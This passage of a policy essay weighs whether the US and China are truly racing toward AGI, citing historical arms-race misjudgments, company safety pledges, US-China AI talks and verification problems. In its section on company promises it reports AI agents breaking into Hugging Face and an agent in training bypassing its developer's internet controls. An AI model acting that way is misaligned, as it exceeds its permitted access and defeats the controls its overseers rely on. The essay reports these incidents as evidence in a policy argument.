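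Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the opposing case, arguing that the Chinese state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, then expects companies such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Wu, who runs Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. But his company sells computing power for AI, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the Communist Party intends. The computing centres would also be useful whether or not China is racing. Jamestown's better point is that Chinese companies and the state work closely together, which would give Xi Jinping something to build on if he decided to race.

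China's chip purchases fit the majority view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that Washington lets them buy, as China tried to build up its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government that thought AGI was both near and decisive would presumably take every chip it could get, while one preparing for a contest lasting decades might well buy few and develop its own industry.

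This evidence makes it hard to argue that China has more than an 18% chance of overtaking American companies if they carry on as they are. A higher estimate would be easy to defend if those companies stopped for several years while China continued. The denial argument is therefore a fairly strong objection to a long American halt that China doesn't join, but a weak reason for a Manhattan Project.

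### Races against opponents who were not running

Americans have misjudged this kind of question before. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two large efforts that began with fear of an opponent's lead. One was the atomic bomb project, which scientists urged on Roosevelt because they thought they were racing Hitler. In June 1942 the Nazis decided against a full bomb programme, partly because it would take three or four years and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans did not know this and carried on. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade.

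The second case was the "missile gap". In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles and the United States about forty. Khrushchev had claimed to be turning missiles out "like sausages", but he had far too few to execute the strategy he stated. His boast still helped to provoke a real American build-up.

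The correction went badly too. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that there was no missile gap, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. Khrushchev took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, and nine days later the Soviets exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

Readers of Belfield's essay pointed out that he had picked cases that suited him. Governments also underestimate their rivals, as the Americans did when they expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a warning and had not tried to establish which error is more common. He also accepts that the scientists were arguably right to race Hitler given what they knew in 1939. The denial argument is most persuasive in that case, because even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb could justify a great deal.

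His cases do support spending money to find out whether a rival is racing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival is racing and, if it is, a 50% chance that it will beat a country that stays out. If defeat counts as −150, staying out is worth −22.5 on average and racing −27.4, so a country that has to guess should stay out. If it could find out first, it would race only when the rival was racing, and its average result would improve to about −8.2. The information is therefore worth about 14, most of what the race itself costs. Belfield suggests watching for top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, unusual concentrations of computing power and changes in government spending.

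A race is also hard to leave. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he resigned from the Manhattan Project, the only scientist to do so. The American missile build-up likewise continued after 1961.

Belfield defined a sprint as a project that takes about 0.4% of national income in its peak year, as the Manhattan Project did. Brookings estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, which is about five times that share of the American economy. No president ordered this spending, and most of it is meant to earn money. But an analyst in Beijing who applied Belfield's test would conclude that the Americans were already sprinting, and might recommend that China do the same.

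### What China would do with a lead

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how China would use a decisive advantage in AI, and the leaders may not have decided. Its past conduct offers some guidance. On the whole, China has pressed limited claims near its own borders, often in steps too small to start a war. It fought brief border wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and since 2013 it has built artificial islands in the South China Sea and put military bases on them. It refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. Since 1964 it has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, although that too is only a stated strategy.

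A China with better AI would probably press those claims harder. Ferguson describes how it might take control of Taiwan's trade without an invasion, by asserting a right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring the United States to resist. He expects China to do this in response to an American lead, but it would be easier if China led. The Party already uses AI for surveillance and censorship at home, and would surely use it more.

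This would be a disaster for the Taiwanese and a serious loss for the United States, but it would not be subjugation. If this set the loss from defeat at 50 in the example, China would need a better than 35% chance of winning before racing made sense. However, China has built this record while other countries could resist it, so the record may be a poor guide to what China would do when they could not.

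Xi might also find it easier than an American president to order something terrible, because he faces no election, independent courts or hostile press. But nuclear retaliation and the chance of failure would deter him as much as anyone. No one has produced enough evidence to support an argument for racing that assumes these dangers would paralyse American leaders but Chinese leaders would ignore them.

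### Promises by companies

If racing is a bad bet and losing is worse, both countries would do best if they both held back. But a country that promises to hold back might not do so when the time comes, just as it might not carry out any other plan.

Anthropic's experience is discouraging. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The top American developers often overtake one another within weeks, so the new condition for a pause will seldom be met. This is the denial argument on a smaller scale, in which a careful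 company keeps going because a less careful one might otherwise get ahead. In Anthropic's defence, a promise it would have broken protected nobody, and outsiders now have a better idea of what it would do.

OpenAI paused in 2026 even though it had little lead over its rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in training bypassed the company's internet controls, and OpenAI announced a wider halt to work with its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. These decisions are good evidence that a developer will restrain itself during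 a race when its own product misbehaves, but weaker evidence that it would stop for a year or for a danger it had not yet seen.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei's September appeal to the industry, proposed a more systematic approach in three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but coordination requires other companies to agree, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. This broke no promise, because Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone.

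Ferguson quotes an earlier statement, from May, in which Anthropic urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. The two appeals are consistent if a longer lead would give democracies time to be careful. Ferguson thinks Xi has good reason to worry about how the Americans would use that time.

On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and Trump called it morally binding, which means that nobody can enforce it in court. The companies may well keep it, since it does not limit how capable their systems can be or how fast they can build them.

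### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when they met again in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally regard any American proposal for limits as "a trap". But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

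Little followed until the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). At their September summit in Washington they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). InfoCom, a Greek outlet, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start or which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

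In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). On the 16th the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xi's statement, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), was vaguer. He said that the two countries should coordinate on safety and ensure that AI always remains under human control. On the same day Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes'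 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Both governments will probably keep the agreements of 2024 and 2026, because neither wants a machine to start a war on its behalf. So the agreements are little evidence of whether either country would give up something it does want. Bessent insisted that competition had nothing to do with the Shenzhen agreement, but in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

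Trump may also be less able to keep his promises now. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the economist Guo Shan said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that this had made it harder for him to deliver. An incident channel doesn't need a vote in Congress, but a treaty limiting AI would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the next president could abandon a less formal agreement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

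### What verification would have to show

Restraint has a big advantage over the exit plans that Gwern doubts, because the threat behind it would be easy to believe. If China broke an agreement to hold back, the United States could resume work on its own AI, an order that any president would readily give. China could do the same if the United States broke the agreement, and neither side would have to bomb anything.

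In a trust dilemma, inspections can work without being perfect, but they must find a secret project early enough for the other country to catch up. Suppose the project would take 12 months to produce a decisive system, and the other country would need six months to catch up. Inspectors then have the first six months to find it. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they will succeed in time about 47% of the time, rising to 74% if the monthly chance is 20%. But if better methods cut the secret project to seven months and catching up still takes six, inspectors have only one month, and their chance of finding it in time falls to 10% or 20%.

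They would first have to find out where the chips are. Advocates of AI safety have proposed tags that would let governments track chips' location and use. Without tags, smuggling could leave large gaps in the records. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued. That implies about two-thirds of China's new computing power would come from smuggled chips. Tags on new American chips would not help locate older chips or those China makes itself.

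Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. A data centre that runs a model for customers one month could train a new one the next. If AIs are doing the research, even running an existing model could be part of a forbidden project. The Shenzhen agreement is even harder to check, because satellite images can't show whether an officer or a program approved a missile launch. An army could also change the program in an afternoon.

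The Americans would also have to prove their own restraint, because a rival might not believe them even if they were sincere. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stock. Belfield recounts that the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, but its leaders assumed the United States would cheat and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty provided no inspectors who could have shown them they were wrong. OpenAI's pauses have the same weakness, because Beijing has only the company's word for them. The evaluators and auditors that American companies have promised to admit could supply better evidence, but only if somebody the Chinese trust could see their findings. Companies that fear Chinese espionage will be reluctant to allow that.

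The Cold War suggests a partial solution, to cap what each side can observe the other building. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missile launchers, largely because satellites could count silos and submarines. Satellites could not count the warheads inside, and both countries soon fitted missiles with several warheads each. An AI agreement would probably cap chips and data centres for the same reason, but better algorithms would let both sides build more capable systems under the cap. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a fixed cap would after three years permit systems that had once needed eight times as much. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and either could refuse each time.
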